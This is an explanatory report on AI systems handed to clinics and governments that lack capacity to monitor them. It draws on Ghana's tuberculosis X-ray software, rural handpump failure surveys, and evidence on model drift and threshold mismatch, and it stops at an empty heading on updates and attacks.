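# Deploying AI into institutions that cannot maintain or oversee it

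## What it means to hand an AI system to an institution

Clinics, schools, ministries and local councils now run many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that other organisations built and paid for. Typically a company develops the software, a donor or central government buys it, and an institution with few technical staff uses it for years after the people who installed it have gone. In that time the system can lose accuracy, for example because a clinic's patients, equipment or software have changed. The institution may not find out, and if it does, it may not be able to do anything about it.

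### Tuberculosis software in Ghana

Ghana's experience with X-ray software for tuberculosis (TB) is unusually well documented. In 2009 the Ministry of Health asked ORIO, an infrastructure programme of the Dutch foreign ministry, for a grant and a bank loan to buy digital X-ray machines. Between late 2016 and early 2018 the Dutch company Delft Imaging supplied hospitals across the country with 52 machines and CAD4TB, a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of the disease. Forty-eight of the machines were in hospitals, most of them larger than a rural clinic, and four were in vans or transport cases. Bakker, Krugu and colleagues (2026) studied 26 of the sites in late 2022 for *A mixed-method evaluation of the impact of introducing 52 digital X-ray systems*.

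The program scores each image, and staff send patients who score above a threshold for a laboratory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in Tondo, a district of Manila, where people with high scores give sputum for Xpert, a molecular test for the TB bacterium. If the threshold is too low, staff use up tests on healthy people, and if it is too high, they send sick people home. The right threshold depends on who is being screened, so the Manila team worked out its own. In Ghana, 40% of the health workers interviewed were unsure what the threshold was, and respondents gave figures from 40 to 95. If staff acted on those answers, a patient with a score of 60 could be sent for a laboratory test at one hospital and sent home from another.

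The project provided support while it lasted. It trained 759 health workers, including 77 equipment engineers and 58 IT managers. Delft Imaging's engineers visited every site once a year from 2018, and version 7 of the software replaced version 6 in 2021. Of the 26 machines in the study, 23 were in use, two had nobody to run them, and one had a temporary fault.

The handover came when the project ended in February 2025. A handover is the point at which a donor, builder or supplier passes responsibility for a system to the institution that uses it. The supplier is the organisation that built the system or hosts its model, in this case Delft Imaging. The operator is the institution that runs the system day to day after handover, in this case the Ghana Health Service with its hospitals. Some of the service's engineers had joined Delft Imaging's maintenance visits, and Bakker and colleagues think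 this puts the service in a position to carry on alone. This is a forecast, since they did their interviews more than two years before the handover. Some of them also work for Delft Imaging.

A machine in good working order can still give wrong readings, and dealing with those takes three capacities.

Monitoring means checking over time whether a system still performs as it should. For X-ray software, staff would compare its scores with the results of a reference test (a trusted independent measurement). Ghana had a good candidate in Xpert, which became the country's main diagnostic test for TB in 2017. But Bakker and colleagues found no system for linking a patient's X-ray to the laboratory result, even in hospitals with electronic records, and 86% of facilities kept their data on paper. So a hospital could have both results but no practical way to compare them. A study from Maputo, Mozambique,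 *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, lists the lack of quality assurance among the threats to a similar programme and recommends national monitoring, with periodic recalibration against local patients' outcomes.

Repair means restoring a faulty system to acceptable performance, or replacing it. A trained hospital engineer can fix a detector or a power supply. A model that misreads images is harder to fix, because retraining it takes code and data that normally stay with the supplier. The hospital can adjust the model's threshold, ask the supplier for a new version, or go back to human readers. But Ghana was short of human readers. The project provided 16 viewing stations so that radiologists could read images from distant hospitals, but the evaluators found no evidence that the scheme ever operated. Nobody paid the radiologists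 for the extra work, the national TB programme did not pay for the internet data, and connections were poor.

Correction means finding and undoing the wrong decisions a system has already caused. Suppose a software update lowers the scores in March and the hospital discovers this in November. A new threshold protects patients from then on, but some of the people staff sent home since March have untreated tuberculosis and may be infecting their families. To call them back, the hospital needs stored scores linked to names and addresses, which it may lack even if it monitors well and repairs quickly.

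All of this takes people, data, money, access and authority, which together make up an institution's oversight capacity. Ghana was short of several of these. Staff left after short postings, especially in rural hospitals. Only 38% of TB coordinators reported using the national programme's diagnostic procedure, so even a threshold chosen in the capital might not have been used on the wards.

Without monitoring, a system can fail silently, meaning that it keeps producing outputs after their quality has fallen below an acceptable level, and nobody responsible knows. A crashed program does not count, because the staff notice it. Nor does a mediocre model whose weaknesses the ministry knows about and tolerates. The definition applies only if someone has decided what level of quality is acceptable.

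Bakker and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the software in Ghana, so there is no evidence that it was failing. The TB case counts could have come from either accurate or inaccurate software. Districts with the machines recorded 20.7% more cases than expected from the earlier trend, while the hospitals that housed the machines recorded 22.5% fewer. The evaluators suspect that many patients were diagnosed at the hospital and then registered for treatment at a smaller facility, but they had no control group.

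### How many such systems there are

The Ghanaian project lasted nine years. Newer programmes are bigger and move faster. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), published on 20 January, announced that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation were committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. They aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in African countries by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, with tools that help health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on administration. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria come next, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). The commitment averages $50,000 a clinic, including the value of the technology. OpenAI promised to judge the pilot by whether care improves, but named nobody who would check the tools after the pilot ends.

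In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a four-year, $200 million partnership with the same foundation, consisting of grants, usage credits and technical support. It covers work with health ministries on staffing, supply chains and outbreak detection, and teaching tools for schools in the United States, sub-Saharan Africa and India. Anthropic will also build benchmarks and evaluation frameworks so that governments can see how AI systems perform on health tasks. These should help a ministry choose a model, but a clinic also needs local data to check whether the model is still accurate for its own patients.

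Usage credits also suggest that handover can now leave more control with the supplier. Delft Imaging's machines stayed in the hospitals, but a large language model usually runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can alter or withdraw it after the clinic has taken over responsibility for using it.

On 15 September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion for AI over two years. According to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), the rough split is 40% for education, 40% for health care, 10% for agriculture and 10% for digital foundations such as datasets in neglected languages. No share is set aside for checking systems after deployment, though grantees may pay for that out of the other shares. Pollard reports in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (2026) that the foundation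 is concentrating more on spreading the technology's benefits than on safeguards. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Pollard that the Rwandan pilot would soon include other African countries.

AI systems are arriving while other support shrinks. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Suzman expects the $1 billion to grow, but told Bishop (2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*) that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health. Some of the lost money presumably paid for staff who would notice a faulty tool.

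For governments, the best counts come from Latin America. In *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0*, Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) listed 772 AI systems in 25 countries and territories of Latin America and the Caribbean by mid-2025. Their project at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, had documented more than 1,000 in 27 countries by its first anniversary in spring 2026. The widely cited figure of 234 public-sector algorithms, the number Smart (2024) analysed in *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States*, is out of date, though some of the increase since then probably reflects more thorough searching. All these counts can include systems that governments built themselves, so they don't measure how many were handed over.

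Much less is known about how well the systems work. Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 400 automated decision-making systems in Colombia's public sector and found public information on results for only 23% of them, though the agencies may hold unpublished results. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in a decade. Their organisation, Eticas, sells audits and so has an interest in the matter, but they name the cases they counted, so others can check them.

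They also dispute that a lack of capacity is the root of the problem. They argue that capacity follows funded demand, and that nobody with leverage over these systems has to pay for scrutiny. The definition of oversight capacity used here is compatible with this view, since it includes money and authority. But if they are right, training more hospital engineers will achieve little until a funder or regulator requires the checks.

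Weak capacity is common in rich countries too. A small rural hospital, a town council or a school with one IT technician may buy a predictive system and have nobody who can test it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that evaluation capacity is thin everywhere, but that richer countries have further layers of scrutiny. AI is widespread in government. ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, cites an OECD survey in which 70% of countries had used it to improve internal processes. In the blog's own view, accountability frameworks are years behind. The capacity of the institution running the system is what matters for any one deployment, and national income is only a rough guide to that.

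### The comparison with rural water supply

Few AI deployments are old enough for anyone to have studied their outcomes, but rural water projects have used a similar arrangement many times. A handpump draws water from a borehole, and its seals, rods and pipes wear out with use. From the 1980s onwards, governments, aid agencies and charities installed great numbers of these pumps across Africa and South Asia. They commonly handed each one to a village committee of volunteer users, who were to collect fees, keep a small repair fund and call a mechanic when something broke. Outsiders chose and paid for the equipment, and the project team left once the committee had received some training.

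For decades, researchers have surveyed large numbers of village handpumps, found a sizeable share out of order, and compared ways of paying for repairs and organising mechanics. No comparable record exists for AI, whose failures can also be harder to notice. The first person to work the lever of a dry handpump knows it has failed, and soon the whole village does. But a model that starts to misread X-rays still returns a score for every patient, and the scores look the same as before.

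Some software failures are as obvious as a dry pump, such as a dropped internet connection or an expired licence. A pump can also deliver clear water that contains arsenic or bacteria, which its users cannot see or taste. A failing model is more like contaminated water, because in both cases someone has to run a test to discover the fault.

When an institution lacks oversight capacity, its AI systems may fall below the acceptable level more often, for instance because staff position patients badly or use the wrong threshold. Each failure may last longer. Or failures may only become less visible, without any change in when they start or stop. This would happen if a supplier's routine updates fixed faults that nobody at the clinic had noticed.

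Let *λ* be the number of failures a year, *D* the average number of days before someone responsible learns of a failure, and *R* the average number of further days until the system works properly again. If failures are rare, a system spends about *λ*(*D* + *R*) days a year in failure, and for *λD* of those days nobody responsible knows. (If an update fixes a fault before anyone notices it, the days until the fix count toward *D* and none count toward *R*.) For a dry handpump, *D* is a day or so, and almost all the lost time is *R*. For a model that nobody monitors, *D* could be most of the total. For example, if a system fails once a year and the failure takes 200 days to notice and 20 to repair, halving the repair time saves 10 days, while halving the time to notice saves 100.

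To measure these quantities, researchers would need to study the same software in well-staffed and poorly staffed institutions, using an outside reference test at both. The operators' own fault reports are a poor substitute, because a clinic that never checks its software won't find faults to report.

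## How often rural water points fail

For most of a decade, campaigners for better rural water supply quoted the statistic that 36% of handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa were out of order. The Rural Water Supply Network, an international group of specialists, had published the figure in 2009. It combined experts' estimates for 20 countries, which ranged from 10% to 65%. Nobody could check the estimates because they were not based on public data, and at least some of them described the years 2000 to 2005.

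For *Functionality of handpump water supplies*, Foster, Furey and colleagues (2019) searched the online libraries and data portals of ministries, aid agencies and other organisations for handpump inventories. They used data collected after 2000 that covered a whole country, a representative national sample, or at least one complete region or district. The data came from 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and nine in Asia and the Pacific. After extrapolating to fill the gaps, they estimated that sub-Saharan Africa had 680,000 handpumps in 2015 and that 175,000 of them, or 26%, did not work. Allowing for changes since each survey, they put the range at 22% to 29%. The pumps that did not work represented between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion of investment.

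The 36% and 26% figures cover different countries and come from different methods, so the drop between them is not evidence that pumps became more reliable. Surveys also define a functional water point differently. *Initial project approach for assessing rural water supply functionality* (Wilson, Bonsor and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 111 studies and concluded that comparing the results of different surveys is generally invalid. Thirty-one of the studies gave no definition. Another 38 counted a water point as functional if it was working or in use when somebody visited, and "in use" could mean just that people were standing around it.

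The share of pumps out of order in African countries ranges from 11% in Burkina Faso, based on nearly 53,000 pumps, to 58% in Burundi, based on 229. Seven countries have rates above 40%, but only Nigeria among them has more than 1,200 pumps in the data, so most of the highest rates are also the least reliable. The middle half of the countries have rates between 20% and 34%.

Foster and colleagues think most of their figures understate the problem. Inventories can miss pumps that villagers have dismantled or forgotten. Many surveyors also count a water point as working if it produces only a trickle. The Water Point Data Exchange, a shared database that supplied several of the data sets, counts a water point as functional if any water is available on the day of the visit. Official figures can understate failures even more. In the Indian state of Bihar, a 2012 assessment found 19.5% of handpumps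 out of order, while the ministry's information system recorded 1.9%.

### Breakdowns, repairs and abandoned pumps

Surveyors who visit each pump once learn what share of pumps is out of order that day, which is the prevalence of failure, but not how often pumps fail. Their data don't distinguish a pump that broke yesterday from one that has been dry for eleven months. Surveyors are also more likely to come across long failures than short ones. Suppose that over a year ten pumps in a district break down for three days each, and an eleventh for 300 days. A surveyor who arrives on a random day will probably find only the eleventh pump broken.

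Prevalence depends on how long a pump runs between breakdowns and how long its users then wait for a repair. Let *T* be the average running time and *W* the average wait. (*W* is the *D* + *R* of the previous section.) The pump's availability, meaning the share of time it works, is

*A* = *T* / (*T* + *W*)

If 26% of pumps are out of service, *A* is 0.74 and *W* must be about 35% of *T*. Many combinations of *T* and *W* fit, and a one-day survey cannot distinguish between them. One pump could run for 12 months and then wait 4.2 months for repair, since 12/16.2 is 0.74. Another could run for three months and wait about one. The first breaks roughly three times in four years and the second three times a year, but both are out of service for about 3.1 months in an average year. The first pump needs a mechanic who comes sooner, and the second probably needs better parts.

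In either village, halving the wait or doubling the running time would raise availability to 85%, which may be close to the practical limit. Carter and Ross (2016), in *Beyond ‘functionality’ of handpump-supplied rural water services in developing countries*, used a simple model to show that functionality would not normally exceed about 85% in a population of handpumps of mixed ages. The African shortfall is 11 percentage points when measured against that ceiling, compared with 26 when measured against 100%.

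The availability formula assumes that somebody eventually repairs every pump, but people abandon some of them. If *a* is the share of pumps abandoned, the share out of service is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *A*).

Data from Uganda show how much the extra term can matter. In 2016 Hidden Crisis, a research project led by the British Geological Survey, sampled boreholes with handpumps in the country. *OR/17/029 Survey 1 Results, Uganda* (Owor, MacDonald and colleagues, 2017) reports that 14% of the pumps gave no water but had worked at some point in the past year. Another 30.6% had not worked for at least a year, and the team classed these as abandoned. If the combined 44.6% is put into the simple formula, the result would suggest that a pump that runs for 12 months waits almost ten for repair. Without the abandoned pumps, the wait falls to three months. Faster repairs would help the villages that rely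 on the 14%, but they could do little for a borehole that never had enough water.

Official statistics may also look better because they leave out abandoned pumps. In the government inventory that Foster and colleagues used, 19% of Uganda's handpumps were out of order in 2016. Among the pumps in the Hidden Crisis sample that people had not abandoned, the share was 20%. The match could be chance, but it is what one would expect if abandoned pumps were missing from the inventory. The Hidden Crisis teams found abandoned pumps by asking each village to list every handpump borehole it had access to, and Owor and colleagues then picked one from the list at random.

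### New pumps and old ones

Water points start to fail early. *What's Working, Where, and for How Long* (Banks and Furey, 2016) used the Water Point Data Exchange to compare handpumps, taps and other water points of different ages. Almost 15% were out of order after one year, and 25% by the fourth. Murray's *Rural Water Point Functionality* reports similar results from the Aquaya Institute, a research organisation, which analysed 1,805 randomly selected water points from ten charities' programmes in nine countries. It found that 92% of those built within the previous year worked, compared with 79% of the older ones, whose average age was 3.5 years. The charities were monitoring their own programmes, so their water points may have been better built or better supported than most.

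If new pumps ran for an average of 12 months before breaking down and waited an average of 4.2 months for repair, and those rates stayed constant from installation, 25% would be out of order by the end of the first year. The share would barely rise after that. Banks and Furey found a slower rise than this, which suggests that some problem builds up as pumps age. Worn parts may break more often, villages may run out of money for repairs, or the number of abandoned pumps may grow. Their data don't show which, because they compared pumps from different years and did not follow the same pumps over time.

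Banks and Furey blame the early failures on poor installation. The possible reasons they list include unskilled contractors, badly chosen drilling sites, faulty hardware and a lack of checks after construction. In such cases the village committee may have taken over a pump that was defective from the start. The share of two-year-old water points out of order ranged from 10% in Sierra Leone to 27% in Tanzania, so early failure is not inevitable. An AI system can also be wrong for its clinic from the first day, and staff who only compare this month's results with last month's would not notice.

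Foster and colleagues cite four studies that found a strong relationship between a pump's age and whether it works, including Foster's 2013 analysis of community-managed pumps in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Uganda. They also cite that analysis on how the season of a survey can bias its results. Pump use changes with the season too. In Kwale County, Kenya, 86% of households relied on handpumps alone for drinking water in the dry season and only 6% in the wet season, according to *Sustainable Rural Water Services for All in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2021 policy brief from UPGro, the British-funded programme that included Hidden Crisis.

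Failure rates also vary with ownership and technology, though neither is necessarily the cause. In Cambodia, 20% of communal handpumps were out of order, compared with 5% of private ones. Taps on piped systems are more advanced than handpumps and give people a more convenient supply when they work, but in Murray's data they worked less often. Among water points more than a year old, the odds that a tap worked were 74% lower than for a borehole with a handpump. If 80% of the handpumps worked, for example, only about 51% of the taps would.

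### Pumps that run but fall short

A pump that counts as working may still take several minutes to fill a bucket, break down every few weeks, or deliver contaminated water. The Hidden Crisis teams therefore applied four increasingly strict tests to each borehole.

The first test was whether the pump gave any water on the day. For the second, the team worked the handle for 30 minutes and measured the flow over the last three minutes, which had to reach the design yield of 10 litres a minute. The third test was reliability, and to pass it users had to report fewer than 30 days out of service in the past year. For the last, the team analysed a water sample for chemicals and for thermotolerant coliforms, bacteria that indicate poor sanitary quality. The sample had to meet World Health Organization standards on both.

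Mwathunga, MacDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Survey 1 Country Report*, tested 200 boreholes in five districts of Malawi. Owor and colleagues tested 200 in ten districts of Uganda. *OR/17/024 Survey 1 Results, Ethiopia* (Kebede, MacDonald and colleagues, 2017) gives the results for 172 boreholes in nine Ethiopian districts, all in the volcanic highlands. Each row of the table shows the share of all pumps, including dry ones, that passed that test and every test above it.

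| Test | Malawi | Ethiopia | Uganda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives some water on the day | 74% | 82% | 55% |
| Also gives at least 10 litres a minute | 67% | 59% | 34% |
| Also out of service for under 30 days in the past year | 58% | 45% | 23% |
| Also passes the water quality tests | 41% | 28% | 18% |

On the simple yes-or-no test, Ethiopia does best. On each of the other three it falls behind Malawi, so a minister who compared the two countries by the usual statistic would rank them the wrong way round. Among pumps that gave water on the day, 45% in Malawi and about two-thirds in Ethiopia and Uganda failed at least one of the stricter tests. (The Malawian report's summary says that 42% of working pumps lacked adequate yield or reliability, but that is the share of all pumps. Among working pumps it was 22%.)

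These estimates come from modest samples, and the teams surveyed only where WaterAid, the charity that organised access, considered it practicable. That ruled out 17 of Malawi's 27 districts and 87 of Uganda's 112. The researchers weighted their results to represent the wider areas, but weighting cannot correct for problems that occur only in the places they left out.

Pumps that give water but fail the stricter tests are more like silent failures in AI than dry pumps are, though how much more depends on the test. Villagers know when a pump is slow because they queue for it. They also know when it keeps breaking down, and surveyors learned about reliability by asking them. A ministry whose inventory records only whether water comes out can't see either problem, but the committee that runs the pump can.

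A pump that runs reliably but gives contaminated water is the closest equivalent to an AI model that fails silently. In Malawi and Ethiopia, 17% of all pumps gave plenty of water and seldom broke down but failed the water quality tests. In Uganda, 5% did. Users had little reason to complain about these pumps, and a district officer who visited would have marked them as working.

The number of pumps in this group depends on the water quality standard, and a more lenient threshold would make the group smaller. Owor and colleagues point out that they failed a pump for any measurable coliforms, whereas a risk-based approach would have concentrated on the worst cases. The reports also describe water quality as generally a matter of service rather than of functionality in the strict sense.

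In a table like this one, the Ghanaian evaluators' count of X-ray machines in use would go in the first row, and the last row would be blank because they had no accuracy figures.

### What the surveys cannot show about causes

To find out why pumps fell short, the Hidden Crisis teams returned about a year later and took 145 of them apart. *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa* (MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues, 2022) reports what they found. At each site, a team spent about a day and a half removing the pipes and rods, pumping out water to see how readily more flowed in from the rock, and lowering a camera to see how the drillers had built the borehole.

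At 19% of the sites (about 30% in Uganda), water moved through the rock too slowly to sustain a handpump. Village committees could not have fixed this through maintenance, because the drillers had chosen a poor spot or there was no good one nearby. At 38% of sites, the cylinder (the underwater chamber that holds the piston) hung less than 10 metres below the water table, where it is more likely to run dry during heavy use.

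The equipment was in bad shape almost everywhere. Among the pipes that carry water to the surface, 53% of the galvanised steel ones had corroded, and 82% of the plastic ones had cracks, wear or other damage. Many were probably substandard when new. In Uganda, about 98% of the galvanised pipes had a thinner protective coating than the design requires, although corrosion may have removed some of it. Specialists had known about the problem for decades before the Ugandan government banned galvanised parts, and UPGro credits its research with persuading the government to do so.

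Some repairs made later problems more likely. When villagers could not afford a new length of pipe, mechanics cut out the damaged part and joined the rest. The pump worked again, but each such repair shortened the pipe and raised the cylinder in the borehole, closer to the level at which it would suck air. MacAllister and colleagues think this may help explain why the cylinder's position mattered in their statistical analysis. A record of only breakdowns and repairs would show each of these jobs as a success.

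The percentages from the dismantled pumps do not describe all pumps in the three countries. Bad pumps are over-represented because the researchers deliberately chose about ten sites in each country from each of six categories, from fully functional to abandoned. Their statistical analysis used 93 boreholes and left out the dry and abandoned ones. Boreholes where water moved slowly through the rock tended to have low yields, and those with a poor layout tended to be unreliable. The condition of the pipes and other parts had no significant effect.

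This result does not show that corroded pipes are harmless. MacAllister and colleagues attribute it to nearly all the pumps having poor parts, which left few good ones for comparison. Mechanics might also have replaced parts in the year between the two visits. Researchers who study AI in clinics could face the first problem. If no clinic in a sample monitors its software, comparing the clinics will not show what monitoring would have achieved.

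The evidence on institutions is even harder to interpret. Besides running physical tests, the teams scored each village's arrangements for money, maintenance, decision-making and outside support. Mwathunga and colleagues rated these arrangements functional or better at 86% of sites in Malawi, and Kebede and colleagues at 85% in Ethiopia. Owor and colleagues rated them weak at 70% of sites in Uganda. Uganda, with the weakest management, also had the fewest working pumps. This is consistent with oversight capacity determining whether equipment lasts, but Uganda also had the least productive rock of the three countries and groundwater that corrodes steel. Three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

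Comparisons within countries give the idea less support. In Malawi, a first look at the data showed no simple relationship between how well a village managed its pump and how well the pump worked. UPGro reached much the same view across its research. The strongest link it found was between pump performance and whether a community could afford and obtain repair services.

Even a clear association between active committees and working pumps would leave the direction of cause uncertain. Collecting fees may help a committee keep its pump running, but villagers may also stop paying, and committees may stop meeting, once a pump has failed for good. Surveyors who visit only once find a broken pump and an inactive committee and cannot tell which failed first. Private owners in Cambodia may look after their pumps better than communities do, or they may be richer or have installed pumps that are easier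 to repair.

Changing how pumps are maintained and measuring the result gives better evidence about why they stay broken than a survey can. In Kenya, according to UPGro, a professional repair service cut the time pumps stood broken from months to a few days. The rock under the villages had not changed, so it cannot explain the improvement. But the villages had chosen to sign up, and may have been the ones most willing to pay.

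## How AI systems lose accuracy without anyone noticing

A model can become less accurate even if it doesn't change. A program on a hospital's computer that gives an X-ray a score of 62 today will give the same file the same score in ten years. But its accuracy depends on how well its scores match the patients' true condition, and that match can be poor from the first day or get worse as things around the program change.

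Some AI systems fail on arrival, meaning they never work well enough at the new site. Others start well and get worse, often through drift, a change over time in the model's inputs, the people it serves or the meaning of the outcome it predicts. Suppliers can also cause problems by replacing the software, withdrawing it or leaving it open to attack. One good test at the site can catch a failure on arrival, but somebody has to keep testing to catch later decline.

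### Models that never fitted the site

In *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, the radiologist Datta describes a team at a private Delhi hospital that spent two years building software to read chest X-rays. It was 95% accurate on their test images. The software was then sent to a health centre in rural Sonipat because the centre had no radiologist. The X-ray machine there was older, the images were grainier and the patients had different diseases. Within weeks the software was producing wrong reports, and nobody at the centre could tell which ones were wrong. The team found out only when they checked the reports themselves, and the results were so bad that the project shut down. Datta names neither the hospital nor the software, and calls the story "not a completely hypothetical scenario". It illustrates how an AI system could fail without anyone noticing, but it isn't evidence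 of how often that happens.

A similar mismatch was easy to see in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using Google's software to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the software was more than 90% accurate and could give a result in under ten minutes, while a specialist's reading could take ten weeks. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images because the quality was too low. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections added to the delays,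 and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

The rejection rule frustrated everyone, but it probably prevented some wrong readings by stopping the software from answering when it might have been wrong. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai trial, in which the system was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard, but Thailand has only about 200 of them and could hardly do this for all 4.5 million of its people with diabetes.

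The accuracy of AI software can depend heavily on the camera and on the training of the person using it. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested software developed on photographs taken through dilated pupils. Field workers with little training went house to house in 20 regions of India with a handheld camera and photographed 11,199 people with diabetes without dilating their pupils. The software caught only 62.7% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged needed referral. Image quality varies in rich countries too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on research at Temple University in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

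The best evidence on differences between sites comes from tuberculosis software, because many teams have compared the same few products with laboratory results. They commonly report three measures. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Unlike these two, the area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

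*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from the same 774 South Africans. The best two had AUCs near 0.9, and three fell below 0.8. The products generally did worst on older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. The same score also meant different things on different products. Among people without tuberculosis, the median score was 0.02 on one product and 0.43 on another, although both used a scale from 0 to 1. A clinic that switched products but kept its old score threshold for further testing could test almost nobody or almost everybody.

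The same product can also perform differently in different places. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* reports an AUC of 0.81 for InferRead, a Chinese program, compared with 0.85 in an earlier South African evaluation. The difference is small, and 37% of the Zambian participants had HIV, twice the South African share. Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024) found a much wider range in *Head-to-head comparison of diagnostic accuracy of TB screening tests*. They combined CAD4TB, the program used in Ghana, with a blood test, and chose cut-points that gave 90% sensitivity across patients from five countries. At those cut-points, sensitivity was 100% in India and 62.1% in the Philippines. Only 29 of the Philippine patients had tuberculosis, so the true figure there could be anywhere from 42% to 79%. Even so, a health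 ministry in Manila that relied on the 90% average would probably have missed far more patients than it expected.

Mozambique's national tuberculosis programme used software called qXR, which scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease. The programme had adopted the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 until it could work out its own. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* applied that threshold to 238 patients in Maputo with advanced HIV disease, in whom tuberculosis often looks unusual on an X-ray or does not show at all. The software missed 58 of the 116 people whom doctors diagnosed with tuberculosis. Most of those diagnoses rested on clinical judgement, and some may have been wrong, but the software also missed 11 of the 24 that a laboratory confirmed, a similar proportion. These errors harmed no patients because the clinic's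 doctors did not use the scores.

An earlier version of qXR did better at the same threshold in Uganda. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) estimated its sensitivity at 79.1% among members of the public. The software version, the patients and the definition of a case all differed between the two countries, so the gap has no single explanation.

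A threshold that works in one country sometimes works in others. In *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, a study in Lesotho and South Africa, CAD4TB version 7 reached about 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 27. In the five countries that Crowder and colleagues studied, it reached the same sensitivity at 28.6. The Ghanaian health workers, whose hospitals had moved to version 7 by then, reported thresholds of 40 and above. A programme may deliberately set a high threshold to save on laboratory tests, but staff who were guessing could have sent home many people whom the threshold from either study would have flagged.

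### Changes after installation

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested how four common types of model age, using 32 data sets covering hospital delays, flight delays, share prices and weather. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and repeated this thousands of times with different start dates. Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one data set, a neural network failed after a year but a simple linear model kept working.

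The 91% figure counts declines of any size, so it does not mean that 91% of models became useless. It also comes from simulations with fairly simple models that predicted numbers, and language models and models that read images may lose accuracy differently. The most useful finding for an operator is that a model can fail without any obvious change in the data. Vela and colleagues deliberately left out data sets with sudden jumps, and some models still failed. A clinic that only watched for unusual patients or images could miss such a failure.

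Drift takes different forms. Suppose a model uses an X-ray, *x*, to estimate whether a patient has tuberculosis, *y*. The mix of images can change, which is a change in P(*x*). The disease can become more or less common, which is a change in P(*y*). Or the same image can come to imply a different diagnosis, which is a change in P(*y*|*x*).

The mix of images an AI system receives changes when a hospital buys a new detector or a new radiographer positions patients differently. The Indian study with handheld cameras gives an idea of how much this can affect accuracy, although its images were mismatched to the system from the start.

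A change in how common the disease is can alter a model's usefulness even if the model makes errors at exactly the same rate as before. Let *p* be the prevalence of the disease, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The share of alarms that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe retinopathy. In the study's sample, 3.7% of patients had severe retinopathy, and the middle row of the table uses that prevalence. The other rows show what would happen at a higher and a lower prevalence.

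| Prevalence | Correct alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 970 | 324 | 75% |
| 3.7% | 359 | 347 | 51% |
| 1% | 97 | 356 | 21% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most people are healthy in every row. But there are fewer sick people to find, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from three in four to about one in five. This could happen because a screening programme treats most of the existing cases, or because a ministry moves software from specialist clinics to the general public. The number of missed patients also falls, from 30 to 3. Whether the system is still acceptable depends on how many unnecessary referrals the clinic can handle and whether staff start to ignore the alarms.

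Officials can change the definition of what an AI system is meant to detect. Of the 382 people whose laboratory tests were positive in the Ugandan study, 81 had "trace" results, the weakest kind of positive. Sung and colleagues counted them as cases. If a health ministry stopped doing so, the number of cases would fall by about a fifth with the same patients and the same X-rays, and a threshold chosen under the old definition might no longer suit the new one.

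### Updates, withdrawals and attacks

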